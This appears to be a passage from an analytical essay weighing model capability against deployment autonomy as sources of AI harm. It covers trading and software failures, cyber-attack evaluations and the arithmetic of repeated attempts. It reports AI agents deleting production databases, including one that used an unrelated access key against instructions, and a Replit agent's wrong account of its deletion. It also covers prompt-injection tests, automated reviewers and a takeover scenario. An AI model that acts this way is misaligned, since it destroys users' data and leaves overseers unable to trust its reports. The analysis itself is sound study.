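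The economic argument is stronger, but it concerns what people will choose to build rather than what they can build. Gwern acknowledges that regulation or fear of rare disasters may slow or stop the adoption of agents, though he expects the economic pressure to adopt them to remain. The short essay *Tools want to become agents* argues that some of this pressure could come from the tools' own advice. If you ask a very capable tool how best to use your resources, it may recommend that you use it as an agent, since it is one of your most powerful resources. You could still refuse, but you would be rejecting what looked like the best plan available.

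### How much freedom people give their agents

Records of Claude Code use show some of this happening. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found a "deployment overhang", meaning that people give models less freedom than they can handle. The Decoder reports one of the comparisons behind this finding. The evaluation group METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could succeed half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours, yet the longest stretches of uninterrupted work in Claude Code lasted only about 45 minutes. The comparison is loose, because an AI may need much less than five hours to do five hours of human work, and because few people would leave an agent alone with a task that it fails half the time.

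More experienced users give Claude more freedom. According to jc-aiwiki's summary of the Anthropic study, new users automatically approved all actions in about 20% of sessions, while people with at least 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. They hadn't necessarily stopped supervising it, since someone who approves each action can object beforehand, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. But people who never came to trust Claude may have quit before their 750th session, which would exaggerate the effect of experience.

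Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covers about 400,000 sessions, comes closer to separating the user from the model. Claude took about five actions per instruction from a novice and about twelve per instruction from an expert. (Expertise here means knowledge of the task, as judged by Claude from the transcript.) After the researchers controlled for the month, model family, type of work and other factors, each step up a five-point scale of expertise still went with 9% more actions, or about 41% more from novice to expert. This is much smaller than the original gap. Users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it.

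Surveys of software developers suggest that personality matters too. In *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), developers with more AI experience or more tolerance for risk accepted more autonomy, but years of experience in software made no clear difference. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) compared 11 kinds of development work and found that autonomy varied much more between developers than between activities, though about 70% of the variation came from neither.

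A company can also change how much autonomy an AI has for most of its users at once. In August 2026, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers, so an automated check now reviews each action in place of the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users had been approving 97% of requests, and that a quarter of interactive sessions already began with the permission checks turned off. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, Anthropic replaced one request with an obviously dangerous command. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check caught 89% of the same commands. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects, but their catch rate fell to about 5% after 50 requests, which looks like fatigue.

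This episode supports both Feng and Gwern. Anthropic raised autonomy by changing a setting, as Feng and colleagues say developers can. It also had the kind of incentive Gwern describes, since business customers who used auto mode submitted about 25% more code changes. Capability also mattered, because the change required a model good enough to do the checking. Better models made the extra autonomy more attractive, but Anthropic still had to decide to grant it.

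### Why everyday data can't settle the dispute

Capability and autonomy have mostly risen together, so it is hard to tell which is responsible when something goes wrong. Suppose a company had two serious incidents in 2024, when it used a weak model and a person approved every action. In 2026 it uses a strong model that acts alone, and it has 20 serious incidents.

| | A person approves each action | The model acts alone |
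|---|---|---|
| Weak model | 2 incidents | Unknown |
| Strong model | Unknown | 20 incidents |

The company can't explain the increase without knowing how many incidents the strong model would have caused with approval and how many the weak model would have caused acting alone. If the first number is 20 and the second is two, intelligence caused the increase. If the first is two and the second is 20, autonomy did. If both are two, the extra 18 incidents required both a strong model and the freedom to act, as Aguirre and Bengio would expect, and removing either would prevent them.

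More data of the same kind wouldn't help, because companies rarely give weak models that much freedom or keep strong ones under such close supervision. Users also choose their own settings. Among Claude Code sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Auto mode's automated check may well have prevented some harm, but users who chose manual approval may also have been doing riskier work.

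Four comparisons would be more informative.

| Comparison | Result that would favour the intelligence view | Result that would favour the deployment view | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model with different permissions | Harm stays much the same, because the model gets around the limits. | Harm falls sharply as permissions shrink. | Taking away tools also reduces what the model can do. |
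| Different models in one setting | Stronger models do much more serious harm. | The choice of model makes little difference. | Models differ in their training as well as their capability. |
| Weak systems at huge scale | The harm stays limited, and people can repair it. | Weak systems cause a catastrophe or come close to one. | Nobody can safely run the experiment, so the evidence has to come from accidents. |
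| Strong systems with few permissions | They do serious harm through their answers, or gain access that nobody gave them. | They stay harmless for years while doing useful work. | A system that was waiting for an opportunity would look harmless too. |

A test that Anthropic commissioned from the firm Trajectory Labs includes small versions of the first two. The testers hid malicious instructions in material that agents would read, such as web pages, to get them to leak data or commit fraud, and ran 72 scenarios ten times each. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, 19% of the attacks succeeded when the model had full access, and just under 6% succeeded when an automated reviewer checked its actions. Changing the setting cut successful attacks by about two thirds.

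The difference between models was even larger. Only about 0.1% of the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, even with no reviewer. GPT-5.6 Sol wasn't a weak model, so this gap doesn't show that capability makes models safer. It more likely reflects how each company trains its models to resist such attacks, and perhaps differences between the two companies' products. To isolate the effect of capability, researchers would need to compare models of different strength with the same safety training, running in the same software.

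A strong system with few permissions could still do harm through the person who reads its answers, without breaking any restriction, as in the example of Alice and the boxed AI. A fair comparison would have to track what readers did with the answers as well as whether the system stayed within its limits.

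## Harm already caused by simple automated systems

Several companies have accidentally shown what happens when a weak system fails at enormous scale, which nobody could test safely. The best-documented cases involve share trading, a computer worm and a faulty security update. None of the programs responsible could plan or understand what it was doing.

### The Flash Crash of 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share prices were already down more than 4% when they fell another 5–6% within minutes, then recovered almost as quickly. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission investigated. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) includes an edited summary of their report.

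At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund group began selling 75,000 E-Mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The value of an E-Mini follows the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. The group's program was set to sell, each minute, 9% as many contracts as the whole market had traded in the previous minute. If trading rose from 10,000 contracts a minute to 50,000, the program's sales would rise from about 900 a minute to 4,500. The program did not adjust for the price or for how long the sale was taking.

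This rule is reasonable if heavy trading means that there are plenty of buyers. But trading can also be heavy because the same contracts keep changing hands, which is what happened next:

1. High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell extremely quickly, probably bought many of the first contracts.
2. These traders rarely hold more than three or four thousand contracts, so from 2:41 they began selling. Prices fell about 3% in four minutes.
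3. All this trading raised the volume, so the fund's program sold faster.
4. With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders passed contracts back and forth. In 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 but bought only about 200 more than they sold.
5. Offers to buy fell to less than 1% of that morning's level, and the price dropped another 1.7% in 15 seconds.

At 2:45:28 the exchange automatically paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to recover. In an account the SEC published, CME Group, which owns the exchange, says the price had fallen 12.75 points, or more than 1%, in about half a second just before the pause. The last six points took five milliseconds. A person watching the screen could not have reacted in time.

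The fund's program had sold about 35,000 contracts before the pause. It kept running afterward and sold the other 40,000 or so by about 2:51, while prices were rising. It still followed the same crude rule, but there were now enough buyers to absorb the sales.

Individual shares took longer to recover. Many firms' trading systems had paused automatically when prices fell, which was sensible for each firm but left the market with very few buyers. Some shares sold for a penny and others for $100,000. Most prices were back to normal by 3:00. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at least 60% above or below earlier prices, but let less extreme trades stand, including sales at half price.

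The same fund group had once sold 75,000 contracts over more than five hours, using human traders and programs that took price and time into account. On 6 May it sold the same number in 20 minutes. Traders were also unusually nervous that day, so the two sales aren't directly comparable, but selling at least 15 times faster almost certainly made matters worse.

*The Flash Crash*, a study of trading records, found that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash and had traded the same way on the three previous days. Their speed was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself, but it became dangerous when combined with a huge sale made regardless of price. In a survey that June, more than 80% of American retail financial advisers blamed high-frequency trading and overreliance on computers.

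### How 45 minutes cost Knight Capital $460 million

Knight Capital was a brokerage that handled about a tenth of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how old code cost the firm more than $460 million on 1 August 2012.

Knight used a program to split customers' orders into smaller ones and send them to the market. In 2003 the company stopped using one feature of this program, called Power Peg, but left the code on its servers. Two years later it moved the function that signaled to Power Peg that an order was complete, and didn't retest the feature. In July 2012, Knight installed new code that reused the switch for Power Peg. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

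When the market opened, the eighth server ran Power Peg, which could not detect when to stop. It turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second, and lost an average of only $115 on each. A clerk who made the same mistake once a minute would have lost about $5,000 in that time, and probably less, because so few trades would barely have moved prices.

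Knight lost about $10 million a minute on average. Stopping the program after one minute might have limited the loss to about that amount, though the program didn't trade at a constant rate. The SEC wrote that automated speed can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

Knight's computers sent staff 97 emails mentioning Power Peg before the market opened, but nobody acted on them. Once trading began, engineers removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those too. As Wiener had warned, people who don't yet understand what a machine is doing may not know how to stop it.

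Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were accumulating, but it hadn't linked the limit to anything that could stop the orders. Its positions grew by roughly $2.5 million a second, eventually reaching about $6.65 billion. An automatic limit could have stopped the program almost immediately.

People don't always learn from ordinary failures, though those who think AI danger comes from intelligence assume they do. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data in the real market. It fixed that problem but didn't check whether its other systems could also send bad orders, and its next failure cost about 60 times as much.

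### A worm the length of a paragraph

Knight's faulty code stayed on its own eight servers. Slammer was a worm, a program that spreads itself from one computer to another over a network. In January 2003, it copied itself to at least 75,000 computers, although it was only 376 bytes long, about the length of a 65-word paragraph.

*Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) explains why the worm spread so fast. A single small message could infect a computer through a flaw in Microsoft's database software. The infected computer then sent the same message to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed, without waiting for replies.

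The number of machines infected by the Slammer worm at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds, compared with every 37 minutes for Code Red, a worm from 2001. Growing from one machine to 75,000 takes about 16 doublings, which would take just over two minutes at Slammer's initial rate and ten hours at Code Red's. Slammer slowed down as its own traffic clogged the internet, but it still reached more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Many network administrators were blocking it within an hour, which was quick but far too late to limit the spread.

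Mistakes in Slammer's random number generator limited each copy to part of the internet, though different copies covered different parts. Slammer contained no instructions to damage anything, but its flood of messages disrupted cash machines, flights and an emergency call centre.

Finding the flaw in Microsoft's software took skill, but once the worm's author had written an attack, every new copy of the worm could use it without further human effort. Microsoft had released a fix months earlier, so the machines at risk were those whose owners hadn't installed it.

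### The CrowdStrike update

On 19 July 2024, an update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers. CrowdStrike regularly sends its customers' computers descriptions of new kinds of attack. One new description used 21 pieces of information, but the program reading it supplied only 20, and Windows crashed when the program looked for the missing item. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that earlier tests had accepted any value for the 21st item, so they never revealed the fault.

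CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, according to its *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). By then the update had affected about 8.5 million Windows devices. That was less than 1% of all Windows machines, but Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) attributes the wide disruption to the many critical services that relied on CrowdStrike.

Withdrawing the update didn't fix the computers that had already crashed. It took until 29 July for about 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows programs to be back online. When many computers fail at once, each one can wait longer for repair. If a company's technicians can fix 100 computers a day, they can fix one crash quickly, but a thousand simultaneous crashes will take them ten days.

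CrowdStrike already released changes to its main program in stages, but not updates of this kind, which it classed as configuration data rather than code. The update crashed 8.5 million machines. If CrowdStrike had sent it to 1% of them first and noticed the crashes, about 85,000 would have failed. CrowdStrike's product contains AI models, but they didn't cause the failure.

### AI agents that deleted data

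Unlike these programs, agents based on language models can investigate a problem and choose how to solve it, which gives them new ways to cause accidents.

In February 2026 the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to move a website to Amazon's cloud service. He writes in *How I Dropped Our Production Database* that Claude advised him to keep the site separate from an existing course platform. He combined them anyway, to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.

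Grigorev had recently changed computers and forgotten to bring over the file that recorded what he already had online, so his setup tool started creating everything again. He asked Claude to delete only the duplicates, and meanwhile gave it the old file. Claude loaded the file, then ran a command that deleted everything listed in it, including the real course platform and two and a half years of students' work. Amazon found a backup and restored the data 24 hours later.

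Better judgement would have prevented this, since Claude could have checked the file's contents before deleting anything. Requiring Grigorev's approval might not have helped, because he saw Claude announce the command and thought it sounded logical. Deletion protection, which he turned on afterwards, would have blocked the command unless someone had deliberately disabled it.

Two months later, Claude Opus 4.6, running as an agent in the programming tool Cursor, deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental firms. The deletion took nine seconds, according to *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, by the company's founder, Jer Crane. The agent was working on a test system when it had a problem with its login details. It found an access key in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume, which turned out to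 contain the real database. The next morning, customers arrived to collect cars, and the rental firms had no record of their bookings.

The agent had instructions not to take destructive actions unless the user asked, and a careful engineer would have checked what was on the volume. Narrower permissions would have prevented the deletion even if the agent's judgement had been no better. Crane had created the key to manage web addresses, but it gave access to the whole account at Railway, the company hosting the database. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that customers who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to change their minds, but the agent's command took effect immediately. Railway later recovered the data and added the same delay to that command.

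The command was also dangerous when people used it. Eleven days earlier, another Railway customer had used it on a production database and reported, in *PostgresSQL Volume lost* (2026), "I deleted the wrong one". In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent.

Still, the agent's ability was part of the problem. A weaker agent might have given up when its login details failed. This one found another key and worked out how to use it, but did not check what it was deleting.

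Crane also asked the agent why it had done this, and it listed the rules it had broken. The list matches what happened, but it is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model can write a plausible explanation whether or not it is true. After a Replit agent wiped a customer's database in 2025, the customer told Fortune (2025) that he should have challenged the agent's account of the deletion, which turned out to be wrong.

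### Why the damage stopped

People eventually brought all these failures under control and repaired most of the damage, but Knight had to bear its enormous loss. Antipov (2026), in *База данных уничтожена. Виноват я*, reports that backups restored only part of a database that Claude Opus 5 mistook for a test system in July 2026. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes the loss of months of work. Society as a whole can still absorb losses like these.

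This fits the argument that only a system able to anticipate and prevent repairs can do irrecoverable harm. It also fits the explanation that nobody had connected these systems to anything that could cause greater harm. We can compare the two explanations by imagining changes to either the system or its surroundings.

| Case | A cleverer system, determined to continue | The same simple system in worse surroundings |
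|---|---|---|
| Flash Crash | It moves its selling to another market during the pause. | No exchange can pause trading or cancel trades, so prices keep falling and more of the losses stand. |
| Knight Capital | It hides its trades from Knight's staff. | Knight can't disconnect it from the market, so it trades until the money runs out. |
| Slammer | It looks for another flaw when people block the first. | Its author adds an instruction to erase every disk it reaches. |
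| CrowdStrike | It prevents the company from withdrawing the update. | The update also reaches machines that keep patients alive. |

These systems could have done much more damage. People could stop them without resistance partly because the systems were simple, and could repair the damage largely because of where the systems operated. The Slammer worm is the clearest example, since it could have been written to erase disks without being any more intelligent. Moore and colleagues thought a malicious version would probably have had far more severe effects, and people would have been just as late to respond.

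### Weapons and early warning

Simple systems have already done irreversible harm to individuals. In March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile system misidentified a British Tornado jet as an incoming missile. The Patriot crew had little time to decide and fired, killing both men on board the jet.

Nuclear weapons could do similar harm on a vastly larger scale. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system reported five incoming American missiles, apparently after mistaking sunlight reflected from clouds for launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, reported it as a false alarm, partly because he reasoned that a real American attack would involve far more missiles. An automatic launch order would have bypassed that judgement, as it would have with the geese in Bundy's account.

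A war between automated systems would lack the safeguards that worked in the Flash Crash. The exchange could pause trading for everyone, which it did for five seconds, and the worst trades could be canceled afterwards. No neutral body can pause the fighting between two hostile armies, and nobody can undo a nuclear strike.

It is only modestly reassuring that people have caught such alarms so far. If officers had an 80% chance of recognising each false alarm, they would still catch three in a row, such as those triggered by the geese, the moonrise and the sunlight, about half the time. A failure that destroyed civilisation would also probably leave no accident report, so the surviving records make such systems look somewhat safer than they are.

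A defender of the intelligence view could reply that a nuclear war would probably leave survivors, who might eventually rebuild. If "irrecoverable" means only extinction or permanent loss of control, an accidental war might not qualify. But that definition would exclude one of the worst disasters that machines could plausibly cause. The defender could also point out that intelligent people built the weapons such a war would depend on, but a faulty detector with no intelligence could set them off.

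A more capable detector would help, as long as people didn't then trust it too much. Suppose the chance of a real attack is one in a thousand each year, and the detector never misses an attack but gives one false alarm every ten years. About 99% of its alarms will be false. If engineers make false alarms ten times rarer, about 91% of alarms will still be false, because real attacks are even rarer. A system that launched automatically at every alarm would therefore be far more likely to start a war by mistake than to answer a real attack.

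## Whether scale can make up for a weaker model

Knight Capital's program and the Slammer worm did damage by repeating something simple, but many of the harms people fear from AI are harder to bring about. A weak model that looks for an unknown flaw in an operating system, for example, will usually fail. However, someone who can run millions of copies can tolerate many failures. If enough poor attempts are as good as one excellent attempt, the number of copies may matter as much as how capable each one is.

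### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose a model has probability p of succeeding each time it attempts a task. It fails an attempt with probability 1 − p, so it fails k independent attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, any single attempt will probably fail. But the chance that 100 attempts all fail is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one success is about 87%. If the chance per attempt is only one in 10,000, it takes about 20,000 attempts to reach roughly the same 87%. If the chance per attempt is zero, more attempts don't help, so a million copies of a Go program still can't translate a letter.

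A test score may not show whether a model has a small chance of solving a problem or no chance at all. Two models could both score 2% on a test of 100 problems, one because it has a 2% chance on every problem and the other because it always solves the same two and can't do the rest. If each model gets 100 attempts at every problem, the first will solve about 87 of them and the second will still solve two. Copies that share a blind spot are like the second model, because they all fail on the same problems.

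*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) warns that further training can make a model more likely to succeed on a single attempt but less likely to succeed at least once in 256 attempts. Someone who plans to run a model hundreds of times might therefore do better with one that succeeds less often on the first attempt.

### Ten thousand attempts at one problem

In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) measured how much repeated attempts could help a weak model. They gave models up to 10,000 attempts at each mathematics or programming problem and recorded coverage, the share of problems that at least one attempt solved.

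On a collection of real faults in open-source software, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek fixed 15.9% with one attempt at each fault and 56% with 250 attempts at each. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. Five attempts by the DeepSeek model also fixed more faults than one attempt by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for less than a third of the price.

In other results, p was closer to zero. Gemma-2B, a small Google model, solved 0.02% of a set of competitive programming problems on the first attempt and 7.1% within 10,000 attempts. If its chance had been 0.02% on every problem, it would have solved about 86% of them, so its chance on most of them must have been far lower. Eight models from the Pythia family solved none of these problems in 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect that the Pythia models had seen too little code in training. Yet with repeated attempts,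 one of the smallest went from solving 0.27% of a set of mathematics problems to solving 57%.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) explains why coverage usually rises slowly. If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance that the problem is still unsolved falls quickly, from 13% after 100 attempts to under 2% after 200. But a whole test includes many problems on which the model has only a tiny chance, and those take far more attempts.

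Most tests don't include enough attempts to measure such tiny chances. *CWE-bench* (2026) gave eleven AI agents four attempts each at 250 software security tasks, and 20 of the tasks went unsolved. Some of those may have been impossible for these agents. But if every attempt at a task had a 2% chance of success, all 44 attempts would still fail about 41% of the time. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) shows that even an unlimited number of problems, with a few attempts at each, can't generally determine what many more attempts would achieve. Researchers can forecast that only by assuming something about the chances they haven't measured.

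### Recognising the right answer

High coverage means that a model's attempts usually include a right answer, but someone still has to find it. When Brown and colleagues raised the number of attempts at some mathematics problems from 100 to 10,000, one model's coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.4%. They then tried to pick out the right answers automatically, by taking the most common answer or by having another model score them. With these methods, the share of problems answered correctly rose at best from 40.5% to 41.4% over the same range.

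Voting can even be less accurate than a single attempt. If a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, a vote among 1,000 attempts will almost certainly choose that wrong answer. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) describes this limit and notes that most fields have no perfect check that could replace the vote.

Developers can check software fairly well by running tests, but a faulty program sometimes passes. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gives the example of a model that had to write a program to pick out the positive numbers in a list. The program wrongly turned fractions into whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

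More attempts can't make up for tests that let wrong programs through. Suppose 2% of a weaker model's programs are right, 1% are wrong but pass the tests, and the other 97% fail. If the model keeps trying until a program passes, that program will be right two times in three, however many attempts it took. A stronger model that is right 70% of the time on its first attempt will do better than the weaker model with unlimited attempts.

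Stroebl and colleagues found this pattern when they ran much more thorough tests on programs that had passed ordinary ones. The weaker models' programs failed the thorough tests more often, and some of these models would not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o, however many attempts they were given.

The researchers also weighed the harm of accepting a faulty program against the benefit of accepting a correct one. If the harm is four times the benefit, more than 80% of accepted programs must be correct for the total benefit to outweigh the total harm. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they examined. After that, the models had already solved most of the easy problems, and programs that passed on the hard ones were more likely to be wrong.

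Kapoor and Narayanan usually emphasise deployment over capability, but this result shows a limit to what scale can do. The experiments covered only programming tasks and used older models, so the exact numbers are out of date. The reasoning still applies to any check that accepts some wrong answers, unless someone improves the check.

Later research has found much the same gap. In *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026), doubling the attempts from 8 to 16 raised coverage on a hard set of problems from 60% to 69%, but the accuracy of the answers the system selected stayed at about 38%. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) proves that extra attempts alone provide no information about which candidate is good. It adds that checks on individual steps can provide it, even if they don't come from a stronger model. Such checks could help weak models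 do useful work, but also harmful work.

### Could cheap models find what Mythos found?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations. If much weaker models could find the same flaws, restricting access would achieve less than it seemed to.

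AISLE, a company that uses AI to find and fix security flaws, said that scale could largely make up for a weaker model. Its founder, Stanislav Fort, reported in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that all eight cheap models tested recognised a serious flaw that Mythos had found in FreeBSD, an operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens. Fort argued that a thousand adequate detectives who look everywhere will find more flaws than one brilliant detective who has to guess where to look.

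The models did much worse on a subtler flaw in another operating system, OpenBSD. Only one of the eight produced a full explanation of the flaw, and one classified the code as secure.

Critics in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* pointed out that AISLE had shown the models the relevant piece of code. Mythos had to find the flaw among much harmless code. AISLE's prompts also sometimes included hints. Fort acknowledged both points, but argued that a good system would narrow the search in a similar way before asking the model.

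A more damaging objection was that the eight correct detections mean little if the models also report flaws in safe code. After a reader raised this, AISLE gave six of the models a repaired version of the FreeBSD code, three times each. They wrongly reported a flaw in 12 of the 18 runs, and only one model was right every time.

A false-alarm rate this high would make a large search impractical. Suppose 10 of 35,000 files contain a flaw, and a model flags all 10 along with two thirds of the safe files. It would raise more than 23,000 false alarms. A person spending ten minutes on each would need almost 4,000 hours to check them, or about two years of full-time work.

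The critics also said the cheap models hadn't built a working attack. AISLE had asked the models how an attack might work, and several gave plausible answers, but nobody tested those answers. None of the models produced the method Mythos had used to get around a practical obstacle in the FreeBSD attack. Fort accepted that this kind of invention may be the real difference between Mythos and the cheap models, though he expected the gap to narrow if the cheap models could use tools.

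### Scanning a whole operating system

AISLE then tried the search without showing the models where to look. Fort's *System Over Model* describes a simple scanner that ran a very cheap OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-nano, on about 35,000 files from the core of FreeBSD. For each file, the model wrote a short briefing, looked for flaws and then reviewed its findings sceptically several times.

The scan took ten hours and flagged hundreds of possible flaws. AISLE examined the 30 to 40 that ranked highest, with help from AI coding assistants, and found several real bugs. FreeBSD's developers had confirmed at least one when Fort wrote and were investigating others. The scan, a similar one of OpenBSD and all the related tests together cost less than $100 in model fees.

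The repeated reviews seem to have reduced false alarms, though the samples are very small. In the earlier test, the smallest model wrongly flagged the repaired FreeBSD code in all three runs. Inside the scanner, it never reported that flaw in the repaired code, but it also missed the real flaw in one of three runs.

This is the best evidence in the dispute that scale can partly make up for a weaker model. But Fort expected the scanner to miss most of the flaws that AISLE's own, more elaborate system had found in another widely used program. The cheap model searched widely, but people and coding assistants did the final checking, so much of the judgement came from something more capable.

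Semgrep, which sells code-scanning tools, got less impressive results from a simpler method. In *Needles and haystacks* (2026), it gave five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, eight attempts at each of the same two flaws. When the models had to search a whole file, none gave a fully correct account of either flaw. They did better when given only the relevant function, which is much shorter. Opus 4.6 missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight whole-file attempts, but found at least two of the flaw's three elements every time it saw only the function.

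Eight failures don't show that a thousand attempts would fail, since a model with a 10% chance of success on each attempt would fail eight times in a row about 43% of the time. But if an attempt succeeded, someone would still have to recognise the good report among the others.

The system surrounding the model probably accounts for much of the difference between the two firms' results. GPT-5.4 completely missed the FreeBSD flaw in six of Semgrep's eight whole-file attempts, but detected it in all three of its runs inside AISLE's scanner. Semgrep gave the model a basic request to find the flaw, while AISLE's scanner supplied background, examples of common flaws and repeated reviews. The firms also scored answers differently, so the numbers aren't strictly comparable.

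Each firm's conclusion also suits its business. AISLE sells a system built around AI models, and concluded that the system matters more than the model. Semgrep concluded that models work better after an ordinary program has picked out the most suspicious code, a result it called "not unwelcome". Both found that weaker models do much better when something else narrows the search, and I trust that finding more than either firm's view of Mythos.

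### The same network, three models

Many cheap copies of a model are well suited to finding flaws in separate files, but breaking into a company's network is a longer task in which each step depends on earlier ones. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested three OpenAI models on a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which had strong security and no deliberately planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports a very large difference between the models. The times and costs below come from *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

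| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

An unrelated technical fault stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

The conditions made the task easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra extra access at the start. The result therefore doesn't show that the public version could break into a well-defended company. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security firm Irregular, found that that model's abilities did not extend to fully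 hardened targets.

Even so, the difference between the models is striking, because Sol was already good at many of the separate skills involved. In Irregular's tests of individual tasks, Sol averaged 94% on simulated network attacks and 85% on finding and using flaws, while GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on both. Small differences can become large over a long task. A model that completes each step 99% of the time will get through 32 steps in a row about 72% of the time. At 85% per step, it will succeed only about once in 180 attempts. This may explain part of the difference between the models, though real steps vary in difficulty and a model can often go back and try again.

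Whether enough copies of Sol would eventually have succeeded depends on its chance of success per run. If that chance was 1%, 300 runs would give it a 95% chance of at least one success. At $168 a run, they would cost about $50,000, which many criminals and any government could afford. If it was one in a million, a 95% chance would take about three million runs and $500 million. A short series of failures would be likely in either case, so it can't show which is true. AISI also didn't test a large team of Sol agents that shared what they learned, which might do better than the same number of separate runs.

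Repeated attempts help when a model already succeeds sometimes. *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports that, on an easier AISI network, an early version of Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and a later version in six of ten. If those rates are accurate, the early version would succeed at least once in three attempts about 66% of the time, slightly more often than the later version would in one attempt.

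A real company might not give an attacker three attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 1% chance of success and a 10% chance of alerting defenders, who then lock the attacker out. The attacker will succeed before being locked out only about 9% of the time, however many copies of the model are available. AISI's network had no such defenders. The models differed least at avoiding detection, with Irregular scoring GPT-6 Astra at 52% on evasion and Sol at 51%.

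An attacker who doesn't care which company to rob has an easier job. With a 1% chance of success at each of 1,000 companies, the attacker can expect to rob about ten, because being caught by one company needn't stop the attacker from trying the next. Scale therefore helps criminals looking for any victim much more than spies who want one particular secret.

### Tasks where numbers can replace ability

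A weak model is much more likely to complete a long task if the task splits into parts that are easy to check. Suppose a task has 32 steps and the model has a 50% chance of getting each one right. It would complete all 32 in a row about once in four billion runs. But if a program can confirm each step, and the model can try each one up to ten times before moving on, its chance of finishing is about 97%. It would usually need about 64 tries in total.

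Without the check, nobody would know which result to build on, so the extra tries would be of little use. The method also fails if there is even one step the model can never do, so it matters a lot whether weaker models could have thought of Mythos's way around the obstacle or would have failed every time.

| Task | Does it split into parts? | Is there a cheap check? | Can numbers replace ability? |
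|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in a formal language | Often | Yes, a program can check every step | Largely, unless the proof needs an idea the model never has |
| Scanning software for familiar kinds of flaw | Yes, by file | Partly, because false alarms take time to rule out | To a large extent, with good filtering |
| Swindling strangers by email | Yes, by victim | Yes, the victim either pays or doesn't | Yes |
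| Breaking into one well-defended network | Only partly | Yes, but a failed attempt may alert the defenders | Only while the attacker can keep trying |
| Designing a new kind of weapon | Partly | Usually not, because it takes laboratory work | Very little |

Karnofsky's takeover scenario includes both sorts of task. Its millions of AI copies could split up the work of earning money and looking for poorly protected computers, and they would soon know which attempts had succeeded. But they couldn't try an open attack on humanity many times and keep the best result, because people would respond to the first one. The AIs would need a plan with a good chance of working the first time, and more copies would help only if they could recognise such a plan without trying it.

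## Whether misbehaviour depends on the model or its setting

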